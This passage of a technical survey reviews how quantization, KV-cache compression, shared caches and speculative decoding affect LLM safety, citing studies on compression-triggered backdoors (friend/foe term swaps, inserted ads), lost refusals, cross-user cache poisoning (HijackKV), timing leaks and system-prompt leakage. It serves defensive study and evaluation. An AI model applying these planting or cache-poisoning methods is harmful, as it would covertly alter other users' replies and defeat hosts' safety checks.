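| QVec | 0.4% | 65.6% | −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 69.4% | +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 0.8% | 6.9% | +2.3 |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0.4% | 0.3% | +3.2 |

A host who had seen only the older attacks could reasonably have chosen any of these defences. The newer attack distorts the rounding scale, and Seo and colleagues suggest that this is why adjusting individual rounding decisions no longer helps. Their comparison puts QVec at a slight disadvantage, because Seo and colleagues used one fixed $\alpha$, whereas QVec's developers search for a suitable value for each model.

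Restoring all the observed directions increased the average size of the compressed models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, while the 32-direction version needed only 2.90 GiB. Even the full repair left one planted behaviour, refusal of harmless requests in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 11.3%. The tests did not include GGUF formats. Seo and colleagues also say they haven't tested attacks designed to hide the difference on harmless prompts, though an attacker who knew about the defence would probably try them.

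All these repairs require the original weights, so they cannot help someone who has only the compressed file. ReQOR also uses the original model as its standard of good behaviour, so it would restore any harmful behaviour the original already had.

### Testing the file that will run

Dardini and colleagues report that testing the exact compressed model would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. In one, they altered two English-to-Ukrainian translation models to swap the terms for friend and foe in military messages once compressed. Neither model reversed any of these terms at full precision, but after compression they reversed between 56% and 85%, depending on the model and format. The messages were synthetic and each experiment was run only once, but the difference is too large for either limitation to explain.

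They also knew what to look for. One 4-bit copy scored only about two points lower than its original on a standard measure of translation quality, so a tester who checked only that score could easily have missed the reversed terms. *Qu-ANTI-zation* included behaviour that needs both quantization and a particular trigger in the input, so a test without the trigger wouldn't reveal it. Testing the final file can reveal behaviour that appears only after compression, but it can still miss behaviour that the test prompts don't bring out.

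Testers can search more easily by running the original and the compressed copy on the same prompts and looking for any consistent difference. Changes in how often the model refuses, names a product or writes insecure code are more informative than changes in exact wording, since even Kaya's ordinary 8-bit copies mostly worded their replies differently from the original.

The tester also has to use the right format. When Dardini and colleagues planted the friend-or-foe behaviour for an 8-bit format, one translation model reversed 84.0% of the terms in that format, 46.3% in one 4-bit format and 5.1% in two others. A clean result in one 4-bit format is therefore weak evidence about another. Trying several formats can still help a hub that doesn't know which one its users will choose.

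Compression can also trigger hidden behaviour that was designed to appear under other conditions. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a model built to insert advertisements after a user fine-tuned it. Converting the model to 4 bits also triggered the advertisements, but converting it to 8 bits did not. Safety-testing a 4-bit copy can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who plans to run the model at full precision.

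## Compressed KV caches: refusals lost while quality scores hold

A model's KV cache grows with every token in a conversation, while its weights stay the same size. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that shrinking the cache to about 1% of its size halved the total memory used by an 8-billion-parameter model reading 128,000 tokens. A host that compresses the cache can serve longer conversations, or more of them at once, on the same hardware.

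Cache quantization stores each number in fewer bits, much as weight quantization does. Eviction discards the keys and values of tokens that a scoring rule rates as unimportant, usually because they received little attention from other tokens. The engine must apply either method at runtime, because every request fills the cache with new numbers. Neither method changes the weight file, so inspecting that file can't reveal whether a host compresses the cache.

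### Counting the refusals that disappear

Developers of compression methods mostly check task accuracy and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Ordinary text contains few harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing them without its perplexity changing much.

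Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, therefore counted lost refusals directly. Their measure takes the requests that a model refuses with a 16-bit cache and finds the share that it answers with a $b$-bit cache:

$$F_b = \frac{\text{number refused at 16 bits and answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{number refused at 16 bits}}$$

They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. These included 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, 320 from HarmBench, harmless requests that look harmful, and 541 instruction-following tests. The weights stayed at 16 bits. The models decoded greedily, and the WildGuard classifier judged replies of up to 256 tokens.

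The table shows this flip rate on AdvBench for seven of the models, with perplexity as a multiple of its value at 16 bits.

| Model | Flips, 4 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Flips, 3 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits | Flips, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | ×6,900 | 80.6% | ×10,700 | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | ×1.03 | 17.1% | ×1.35 | 80.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | ×1.03 | 20.1% | ×1.26 | 83.1% |
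| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | ×1.09 | 51.6% | ×9.1 | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | ×1.12 | 1.7% | ×4.8 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | ×1.02 | 0.8% | ×1.5 | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | ×1.10 | 1.2% | ×3.6 | 98.4% |

Qwen-2.5-7B was failing at 6 bits, while Llama and Gemma kept nearly all their AdvBench refusals until 2 bits. A host therefore can't assume that a bit width that worked for one model will work for another. The flip rate also varies by benchmark. For DeepSeek-7B at 4 bits, it was 3.7% on AdvBench and 13.3% on HarmBench.

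Perplexity did not reliably show whether a model had lost refusals. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by 3%. Llama's perplexity nearly quintupled at 3 bits, yet the model kept almost all of its refusals. Perplexity missed moderate losses, but it clearly revealed the worst collapses, which were in Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits and DeepSeek at 3 bits.

Mistral's loss is also less alarming than it sounds, because its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Of the 328 requests it had refused, it now complied with 50, but it also refused about 44 that it had previously answered. The compression clearly disturbed the model, since only 2.7% of refusals flipped at 8 bits, but as with random seeds, many individual verdicts can change while the average hardly does. The 50 lost refusals still matter to a host that has promised to refuse particular requests.

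With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 10.0%. But it also refused 97.2% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 4.8%, so it had lost the ability to tell the two kinds apart. Its instruction-following score had already fallen from 69.5% to 16.8% with a 6-bit cache.

Two people checked WildGuard's labels on 200 replies from four models, and their agreed labels matched WildGuard's on 94% of them. Their flip rate for Qwen was also nearly the same as WildGuard's. Because they counted garbled text as refusal, some of Qwen's replies must have been coherent enough to help, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity in the tens of thousands.

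Greedy decoding doesn't seem to explain the results. When Xu and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on four models at temperature 0.6, with three seeds each, every flip rate stayed within about six points of its value under greedy decoding.

### Wide channels and narrow ones

Each key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. A few channels, called outliers, vary over a much wider range than the rest. As with weights, an outlier makes the rounding coarser for every number that shares its scale.

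Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 100, and another, which helps the model recognise harmful requests, ranges from 0 to 1. If they share a 4-bit scale, it has 15 steps of about 6.7 each, so every value in the second channel rounds to 0 and its information is lost. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of about 0.067 and keep most of its information.

Xu and colleagues argue that a model can lose refusals while its perplexity holds steady because perplexity depends on the whole activation, whereas refusal depends on a small number of directions in it. They estimate that the safety-related part is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise. They inferred this range from the gap between refusal and perplexity rather than measuring it, and it assumes that the refusal directions carry very little of the activation's total strength.

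Their direct evidence comes from changing the scale. They find the layer whose compression causes the most flips by itself, then compress it twice, once with one scale for the whole layer and once with a separate scale for each channel. The score they call Per-Channel Reduction is the share of flips that separate scales prevent:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with separate scales}}{\text{flip rate with one shared scale}}$$

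For Mistral-7B, separate scales cut the flip rate in this layer from 34.2% to 7.9%, a 76.9% reduction. For Gemma-2-9B, they eliminated the flips, but the flip rate with a shared scale was only 5.4%.

A high score suggests that outliers are crushing safety-related information that sits in narrow channels, a failure Xu and colleagues call "outlier-crushes-safety". In "outlier-as-safety", the information sits in the outliers, which already have about as fine a scale as they can get, so separate scales help little. In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each contribute some of the damage, so repairing any one leaves most of it in place. In Yi-1.5-9B, for example, 33 of the 48 layers could each flip more than 10% of refusals when compressed alone.

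The evidence for outlier-as-safety is weak. Xu and colleagues define it by a score below 30%, but the lowest score was 50.0%. They treat Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 54.5%, as leaning toward outlier-as-safety. Yet compressing only the ordinary channels in its most sensitive layer flipped 75.1% of AdvBench refusals, while compressing only the widest 5% of channels flipped 16.1%.

Most of the lost refusals come from compressing the keys, which determine how much attention each earlier token gets. Compressing only Qwen-2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of refusals, while compressing only its values flipped 0.6%. For models like this, a host could keep the keys at 16 bits and still save memory by compressing the values. In Mistral-7B, compressing only the values flipped 8.8%, so its keys and values both need protection.

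This comparison also exposed a weakness in the flip rate. At 3 bits, compressing Llama-3.1-8B's keys flipped 18 refusals, but compressing both keys and values flipped only 8. Xu and colleagues examined 16 requests that flipped only when the keys alone were compressed. Those replies averaged 1,137 characters. With the values compressed too, replies to the same requests averaged 76 characters and were mostly garbled. WildGuard counted the garbled text as refusal, so at very low precision a falling flip rate can mean that the model's replies have become incoherent.

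### Choosing a repair

Xu and colleagues use these measurements to choose a repair. The host first compresses one layer at a time and counts flips on at least 50 prompts to find the most sensitive layer and how many others matter. It then computes the reduction score for that layer, usually from 20 prompts. If the score is high and few layers are sensitive, the host should give each group of 64 channels its own scale. If the score is low, it should leave the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. In intermediate cases, it should do some of both. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor and involves no retraining.

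The table shows the repairs they report, with flip rates on AdvBench. Recovery is the share of flips that the repair removed.

| Model | Cache precision | Repair | Before | After | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | Finer scales | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | Finer scales | 46.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
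| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | Finer scales | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | Finer scales | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 bits | Finer scales | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | Finer scales | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |

The repairs add less than 1% to response time, but they use more memory than the paper suggests. The paper reports 7% extra cache memory for Qwen-2.5-7B and 47% for Phi-3.5-mini, but these figures are the share of layers left at 16 bits, and a 16-bit layer takes four times as much space as a 4-bit one. Qwen's repaired cache would be about 21% larger than a uniform 4-bit cache, and Phi's would be about three times the size of a uniform 3-bit cache. The 3% reported for finer scales seems to be relative to an uncompressed cache and would be about 25% relative to a 2-bit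 cache.

The repairs clearly work, but the rule for choosing between them is less reliable. One layer of Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.5% on the small set of prompts used for diagnosis but 74.2% on AdvBench. Under the published thresholds, the AdvBench score would call for finer scales alone, a repair that left 88.2% of refusals flipped. Xu and colleagues also derived the thresholds from models in the study, so the fairest test is OLMo-2-7B, which they had held back. For that model, the procedure correctly selected finer scales, which removed 97.2% of the flips.

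Protecting more layers doesn't always preserve more refusals, either. With three of its layers at 16 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.6% of its refusals, but with four it lost 5.8%. A host therefore has to measure refusals again after protecting layers.

Some of the damage can be avoided without any diagnosis. Most of these tests used a simple scheme in which all the channels of a token share one scale. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8% and Gemma's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%. It raised the flip rate in none of the eight models tested.

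A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests also helped some models, lowering Mistral-7B's flip rate at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. It helped Qwen-2.5-7B much less, leaving its flip rate at 79.9%. At 2 bits, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate from 58.1% to 74.4%, possibly because the engine compresses the system prompt's keys and values too.

### A test in vLLM

Most of these experiments simulated a compressed cache by rounding the numbers and immediately restoring them to 16-bit format. To test a setting that hosts use, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with an FP8 cache. FP8 formats store a number in eight bits using something like scientific notation, with some bits for its magnitude and others for its digits. The e5m2 format has two bits for digits and e4m3 has three. Between 64 and 128, e5m2 can represent only 64, 80, 96 and 112, while e4m3 has eight values in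 the same range.

With an uncompressed cache, the model refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests. Under e5m2, 30 of those refusals flipped (30.3%, 95% interval 22.1% to 40.0%), and under e4m3, seven did (7.1%, 95% interval 3.5% to 13.9%). Nearly all the changes were towards compliance, so this is stronger evidence of weakened refusal than Mistral-7B's flips. The simulated 8-bit cache, with evenly spaced values, had flipped only 0.2%, so a host could be wrong to assume that any 8-bit cache is harmless.

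The shared-scale explanation doesn't apply directly here, because the steps in a floating-point format get smaller as the numbers do. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the format having too few digits. They tested only this model in vLLM, and it was the most fragile of the eleven, so the result shows that an ordinary setting can remove refusals but not how often that happens.

They also tested whether a host using speculative decoding would notice a collapse in refusals. They used a half-billion-parameter draft model to guess tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B and compressed only the larger model's cache. At 4 bits, refusals on the AdvBench requests fell from 87.5% to zero. The share of accepted guesses fell from 38.8% to 23.5%, and speed fell from 25.3 to 17.0 tokens per second. A host might have investigated that slowdown, though it doesn't indicate a safety problem. At 3 bits, the model still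 refused nothing, but the collapse would have been harder to notice because the model accepted 43.4% of guesses and ran at 24.2 tokens per second, close to normal.

With an uncompressed cache, the baseline for this test, the pair of models refused only 63.2% of 19 plainly harmful requests, compared with 94.7% for the large model in the main experiments. Speculative decoding that preserves greedy output shouldn't cause such a difference, so something else about the setup had probably changed. Even so, the fall from 63.2% to zero is too large to dismiss.

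### Discarding tokens instead

Eviction removes the cache entries for some of the tokens the model has read and leaves the other entries unchanged. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, a method that passes only a chosen share of the prompt's tokens, here 25%, to the model's later layers. They used jailbreak prompts generated by another language model and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Eviction raised the attack success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% when the generator was based on Llama-3.1-8B itself, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when it was based on Mistral-NeMo.

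Ni and Lao suggest that the jailbreak wording attracts most of the attention, so the eviction rule discards the words that state the harmful request, and the model no longer has enough evidence to refuse. Their remedy changes which tokens survive. They apply Arditi and colleagues' method to keys instead of activations, which gives a direction associated with harmful prompts. Each token then gets the score

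$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,h_t$$

where $a_t$ is its usual importance, $\bar{a}$ is the average importance, and $h_t$ is how strongly its key points in the harmful direction, above a threshold. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt.

At $\lambda = 10$, attack success fell from 68% to 13%. The average score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, fell from 47.6 to 46.6, a smaller drop than the 1.6 points already lost to eviction. At $\lambda = 300$, attack success rose to 78%, higher than with no penalty, apparently because the engine was discarding too much of the prompt. All these figures come from a single seed.

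The remedy fits poorly with the explanation, because the penalty makes the engine more likely to discard harmful-looking tokens, which the model supposedly needs in order to refuse. Reading the replies more closely might resolve this, but Ni and Lao detected refusals only by searching for stock phrases.

Phrase matching can badly undercount refusals under eviction, because the model may decline without using the usual phrases. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* describes a test in which Qwen2.5-3B answered 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of neutral text. The engine kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. By phrase matching, refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% with eviction, but a trained classifier found 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A person who read the 56 disputed replies agreed with the classifier on 53 of them.

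In Llama-3.2-3B, the phrase count fell by 57 points while the classifier's count did not change. This false drop is larger than either of the increases that Ni and Lao report, so some or even most of their effect could be a change in wording. However, the two studies used different eviction rules and different kinds of prompt. Eviction can also reduce real refusals: on official HarmBench prompts, the classifier's count for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.0% to 92.5%.

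The false drop depended on both the eviction rule and the length of the conversation. It disappeared with SnapKV, which uses attention to choose which tokens to keep, and also when no neutral text came before the request. A host that evicts tokens should test with conversations as long as its users' real ones, since short test prompts may give the engine almost nothing to discard. For quantization, Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect from adding up to 8,192 tokens of text.

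Eviction can also remove the host's own instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) points out that system prompts are natural targets for compression because many requests reuse them. When a prompt contains several instructions, compression can make a model ignore some and follow others, in ways that are hard to predict. The model can then reveal a system prompt it was told to keep secret. The paper proposes stopping the eviction rule from removing a disproportionate share of tokens from any one instruction.

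Heavy eviction can appear to make reasoning models safer. On 50 jailbreak prompts, SnapKV reduced the average harmfulness of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's replies from 2.92 to 0.78 on a six-point scale. Yang and colleagues found that refusals generally became rarer under cache compression, while replies that tried to comply and failed became much more common. The compression left only 10% to 20% of the cache in normal use. The model's score on a hard mathematics test fell from 46.7% to 20.0%, so a quality check would have detected the damage in this case. A milder setting that preserved more of the model's ability might also preserve more of its ability to do harm.

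Nobody has shown whether closed services lose refusals in this way. All of these studies tested open-weight models, none near the current frontier. Measuring flips requires running the same model with and without compression, but a caller can't turn off a service's cache compression or see which format it uses. The company running the service can make this comparison and could publish the results.

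## Shared KV caches: one user's request affecting another's

Compression changes the cache for one request at a time. An engine can also keep a request's keys and values after replying and reuse them when a later request contains the same text, which avoids much of the work of reading a long prompt. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites early tests in which reuse made graphics processors 1.5 to 10 times as fast. Providers pass on part of the saving, and OpenAI discounts reused input by up to 95%. But if the later request comes from a different user, one person's request can affect how the engine handles another's.

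### Two ways to reuse a cache

Suppose a request has three chunks of text: a company's standing instructions, a customer's email and the company's returns policy. The engine computes keys and values for all three and stores them. A second request contains the same instructions, followed directly by the returns policy.

With exact-prefix reuse, the engine reuses stored values only for the tokens before the first difference between the two requests, so it reuses the instructions and recomputes the returns policy. With position-independent reuse, the engine looks up each chunk by its own text, wherever it appears, so it reuses both.

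This matters because a token's keys and values depend on more than the token itself. After the first layer, the model computes them from activations that already reflect the earlier text. The stored values for the returns policy therefore carry some influence from the customer's email. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the three chunks, then in general

$$\mathrm{KV}(c_3 \mid c_1, c_2) \neq \mathrm{KV}(c_3 \mid c_1)$$

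where each side is the set of keys and values for the returns policy, computed after the chunks listed to the right of the bar. The second request needs the values on the right, but position-independent reuse gives it the values on the left. The model then answers using values computed after an email that isn't in the request. Exact-prefix reuse avoids this because identical earlier text produces identical values, apart from small rounding differences.

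vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how an engine can enforce an exact match. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{tokens in block } i,\ \text{other identifying data})$$

Each hash depends on all the text up to that point, so the returns policy gets a different hash when it follows a different email. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that if two different texts share a hash, which is called a collision, a request can read another prompt's blocks. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, a cryptographic hash designed to make collisions practically impossible. vLLM also offers a faster hash, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between customers.

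Exact matching is inconvenient for systems that retrieve documents and insert them into prompts, because the same document often follows different text. LMCache's *CacheBlend* describes an optional feature that reuses any repeated chunk and recomputes a small fraction of the tokens to limit the mismatch. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the context taken from such a cache. Without recomputation, the model's accuracy on a set of questions fell from 73% to 58%. Recomputing a tenth of the reused tokens with CacheBlend's method raised it to 68%.

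### A normal request that gets an altered reply

Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary user can exploit this mismatch, which engineers had treated as a quality problem. The user sends a request that puts text they chose before a widely used passage, such as a company's FAQ. The engine stores values for the passage that reflect the earlier text. When another user's request contains the same passage, the engine reuses those values, which can change the reply.

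The second user's input contains nothing hostile, so a filter that reads it has nothing to detect. If an auditor replayed that request on an empty cache, the model would give its normal reply. A filter might catch the first user's request, but the defences in the study all act on the cache.

The researchers tested models of about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They drew 200 questions from each of four datasets, two of them medical, and chose a wrong answer to each question in advance. They report an average success rate of 94% with a single attempt. Their detailed results suggest that this figure counts any change to the answer, while the chosen wrong answer appeared about 90% of the time on average. The lower figure is better evidence that the attacker controls the reply, because reusing a cache changes some answers anyway. When the researchers put random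 text before the passage as a control, the chosen answer never appeared.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as the engine used CacheBlend's method to recompute more of the reused tokens. As before, 30% of the context came from the cache, and accuracy without reuse was 73%.

| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Accuracy without an attack | Chosen wrong answer under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 100% |
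| 10% | 68% | 89% |
| 20% | 71% | 81% |
| 30% | 72% | 73% |
| 40% | 72% | 55% |
| 50% | 72% | 38% |

At 30% recomputation, accuracy is almost back to normal, but the attack still succeeds nearly three times in four. A host that chose its setting by checking quality would therefore leave most of the risk. These figures may understate the risk, since an attacker who prepared for recomputation could raise the success rate by up to 19%. Compressing the cache gave almost no protection, with the attacker's chosen answer still appearing 97% of the time on average.

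The attack also worked when little of the second user's context came from the cache. When 10% came from the cache and the engine recomputed a tenth of that, the chosen answer appeared 53% to 71% of the time, depending on how the engine picked the tokens to recompute. When 50% came from the cache, the answer appeared at least 96% of the time. The effect faded as a conversation went on, but the average success rate was still 47% after 2,048 tokens of unrelated text.

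These rates apply only if the host shares a position-independent cache between users and the same passage appears in both requests. The cache must also not already hold values for that passage, and the altered values must remain there until the second request arrives. The passages that other users are most likely to send are also the most likely to be cached already, so Zhang and colleagues think the attack is most practical with moderately popular material, such as shared documents or code files. Their main experiments assumed that the cache had room for the altered entry, so the 94% doesn't account for the chance that it didn't.

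The attack also achieved its highest rates only when the attacker had a copy of the model. When the researchers prepared the attack on Llama-3.1-8B and used it on other models, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 32% to 41% of the time on two Qwen models of similar or larger size and 35% to 38% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the two models where the attack worked worst, the chosen answer appeared at most 18% of the time, although most answers still changed. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own machines and measured wrong answers and spoiled code, not whether models stopped refusing harmful requests. The experiments show that one user can alter another's reply on such a system, but not how often this would succeed on a busy commercial service.

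In October, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) reported a related attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*. It targets systems that store and reuse a model's reasoning, and the attacker works entirely through a chat interface. Success rates reached 79% when the same question came up again and ranged from 16% to 46% on related questions.

### Attackers who can already write to the cache

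Other studies assume an attacker with much more power. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) describe History Swapping, in which an attacker with read and write access to the cache waits until the model is replying, then replaces part of the cache with values from a different conversation. They asked four Qwen3 models about making espresso and swapped in values from an explanation of how stars live and die.

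The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, and in all 64 the swap had overwritten every layer of the model at the chosen positions. Full overwrites seem to have made up a third of the configurations, which would mean that about 59% of full overwrites changed the topic. Some of the others produced repetitive nonsense. The results rest on one pair of topics, but they show that the contents of the cache can override the visible prompt.

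This is a much weaker threat to a hosted service than HijackKV because few people could carry it out. Customers can send requests but can't normally write to the host's memory. An intruder who can has already broken through the main defences and may well be able to change the prompt or the reply directly. Ganesh and colleagues do describe narrower kinds of access, such as tampering with caches kept in storage or intercepting them as they move between trusted and untrusted hardware. Encrypting and authenticating the cached values would address those cases, but it wouldn't stop HijackKV, because there the engine itself computes and stores the values.

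Hardware faults can also change a cache without a customer's request. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* cites CacheTrap, which altered a model's behaviour by flipping a single bit in the cache. CacheTrap's developers demonstrated the flip on a real graphics card. The paper also describes bit flips in a block that several requests share. Most of these flips changed the replies but left them coherent, affected only requests that used the block, and persisted. Exact-prefix matching can't prevent this, because the text still matches after the stored numbers have changed.

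### What response times reveal

A shared cache can also leak information, even when every reply is correct. The engine starts replying sooner if it has already processed the beginning of the prompt. A caller can send a guess at another user's prompt, time the first token, and sometimes tell whether someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested this on 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. For each test they collected 250 response times for prompts that should have been in the cache and 250 for new ones, using long strings of random letters that nobody else would have sent. They then measured the largest gap between the two sets:

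$$D = \max_t \big(F_{\text{cached}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\big)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of replies that began within time $t$. They reported caching only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred million tests, and they set a stricter limit when they ran several tests. To find out who shared the cache, they had one account send the first prompt and another try to reuse it.

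Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this affected an embedding model, while GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organization, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its problem before the paper came out.

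An attacker can use the leak to confirm a guess more easily than to recover an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct other users' prompts one token at a time, because a single wrong token ends the match and they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token. Repeating a measurement is also difficult because the first guess caches the guessed text. Short prompts gave little or no signal. A prompt built from a known template with a few private details would be easier to guess, and the researchers don't rule out better attacks.

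Callers can test for sharing themselves, and each test in this study cost less than $9. But a test that finds no sharing isn't conclusive. The timing test found no difference for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits. The reported counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Fahey found in November and December 2025 that an intermediary can undo a provider's isolation of caches between accounts. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests from many customers to many providers, and by default it uses its own account with each provider. Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. None of the three providers shared caches between accounts that contacted it directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported reused text in 100% of the tests between different customers, and response times showed clear sharing at Fireworks. OpenAI reported reuse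 in 4.8% of requests, which is far below Fahey's usual threshold for detection, but with nearly 3,900 matching random tokens, even a few hits are hard to explain without sharing.

Cache sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. The providers had separated their own customers correctly, but they treated all of OpenRouter's customers as a single customer. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

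### Who shares caches now

The large providers now document much stricter limits. The table gives the defaults described in their documentation, and the Anthropic and OpenAI pages are current as of November 2026. A workspace is a subdivision of a customer's account.

| Service or engine | Who can reuse the same cache |
|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | Users of one workspace |
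| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Google Cloud | Users in one organization |
| OpenAI's API | Users in one organization and processing region |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Users of one subscription |
| Weights & Biases Inference | Possibly any customers on the same infrastructure |
| vLLM | Anyone using the same server |

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's guide, a cache is reused only when the whole prefix matches, which rules out HijackKV's attack even within an organization. Microsoft states the limit for Azure in its description of in-memory caches. Weights & Biases lets callers isolate their cache entries by adding a salt, a value included in the cache's hash. vLLM offers the same option, but a request without a salt can reuse any matching entry that also has none. Weights & Biases and vLLM both match exact prefixes, so sharing a cache exposes customers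 to timing leaks but not to HijackKV.

SGLang also reuses prefixes across requests. In LMCache, CacheBlend is off unless the operator chooses a particular engine when starting the server. A host that turned it on and served several customers from one cache could meet HijackKV's main conditions. The documentation for the commercial services in the table doesn't describe position-independent sharing between customers, and nobody has published a count of private hosts that allow it. Zhang and colleagues disclosed their findings to the founders of a startup selling this kind of reuse and arranged to discuss safer designs.

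### What the defences cost

Giving each customer a separate cache stops both HijackKV and timing leaks between customers. Sources disagree about how much this hurts performance. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that restricting reuse to one user's session drastically reduces cache hits, uses more memory and loses much of the speedup. Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users seldom send the same long prefix. vLLM's guide says that salting doesn't compromise performance.

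Isolating caches probably adds more computation when users have more text in common. If 1,000 users of one application send the same 10,000-token instructions, the provider can process them once with a shared cache, but up to 1,000 times with separate caches. Unrelated companies rarely send the same long openings, so isolating organizations should add much less computation than isolating every user within them. This may be why the large providers separate caches by organization or workspace. An application whose users shouldn't learn about each other can separate them further, and OpenAI lets it do this by assigning each user a different cache key. Fahey recommends that gateways pass on a similar identifier for each customer, provided that the provider keeps the caches for different identifiers separate.

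A host can also hide the leak by delaying cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. The host still saves computation, but users lose the faster responses, which are much of the reason for having a cache.

Exact-prefix matching stops HijackKV without giving each user a separate cache, because an altered passage is reused only for requests that also contain the text before it. It slows replies in systems that insert the same documents in different places, since the engine has to process each document again. It does not prevent timing leaks, and the caches in Gu and colleagues' audit used exact-prefix matching.

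A host that wants position-independent reuse can compute each shared passage separately, with nothing before it, so that no user's text can influence the stored values. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is less applicable to such systems. But the stored values don't reflect the text that precedes the passage when the engine reuses them, so the host must accept lower quality or recompute some of them.

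Recomputing reused tokens can also directly reduce the attack's success rate, but the computation required rises quickly. With one strategy, recomputing 20% of the reused tokens left the success rate at 73.0%. Recomputing 80% cut it to 11.5%, but took about 3.5 times as much computation and repeated most of the work the cache was meant to save.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest recomputing part of a passage and rejecting the cached entries if they differ too much from the recomputed ones. They didn't test this, and a suitable threshold may be hard to find. In their measurements, harmless reuse already changed keys by about 50% and values by about 25%, while random noise of 20% was enough to alter a model's output. A strict threshold would therefore reject most legitimate reuse, but a looser one could let altered entries through.

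## Speculative decoding: exact and relaxed verification

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses tokens and the large target model accepts or rejects them, so the draft model can also affect the reply.

Draft models can be much worse at refusing than the models they draft for. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 200 jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks failed 89.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter target model, but only 19.5% of the time against the 0.6-billion-parameter draft model. Whether this weakness affects the output depends on the rule for accepting the draft model's guesses.

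### The acceptance rule

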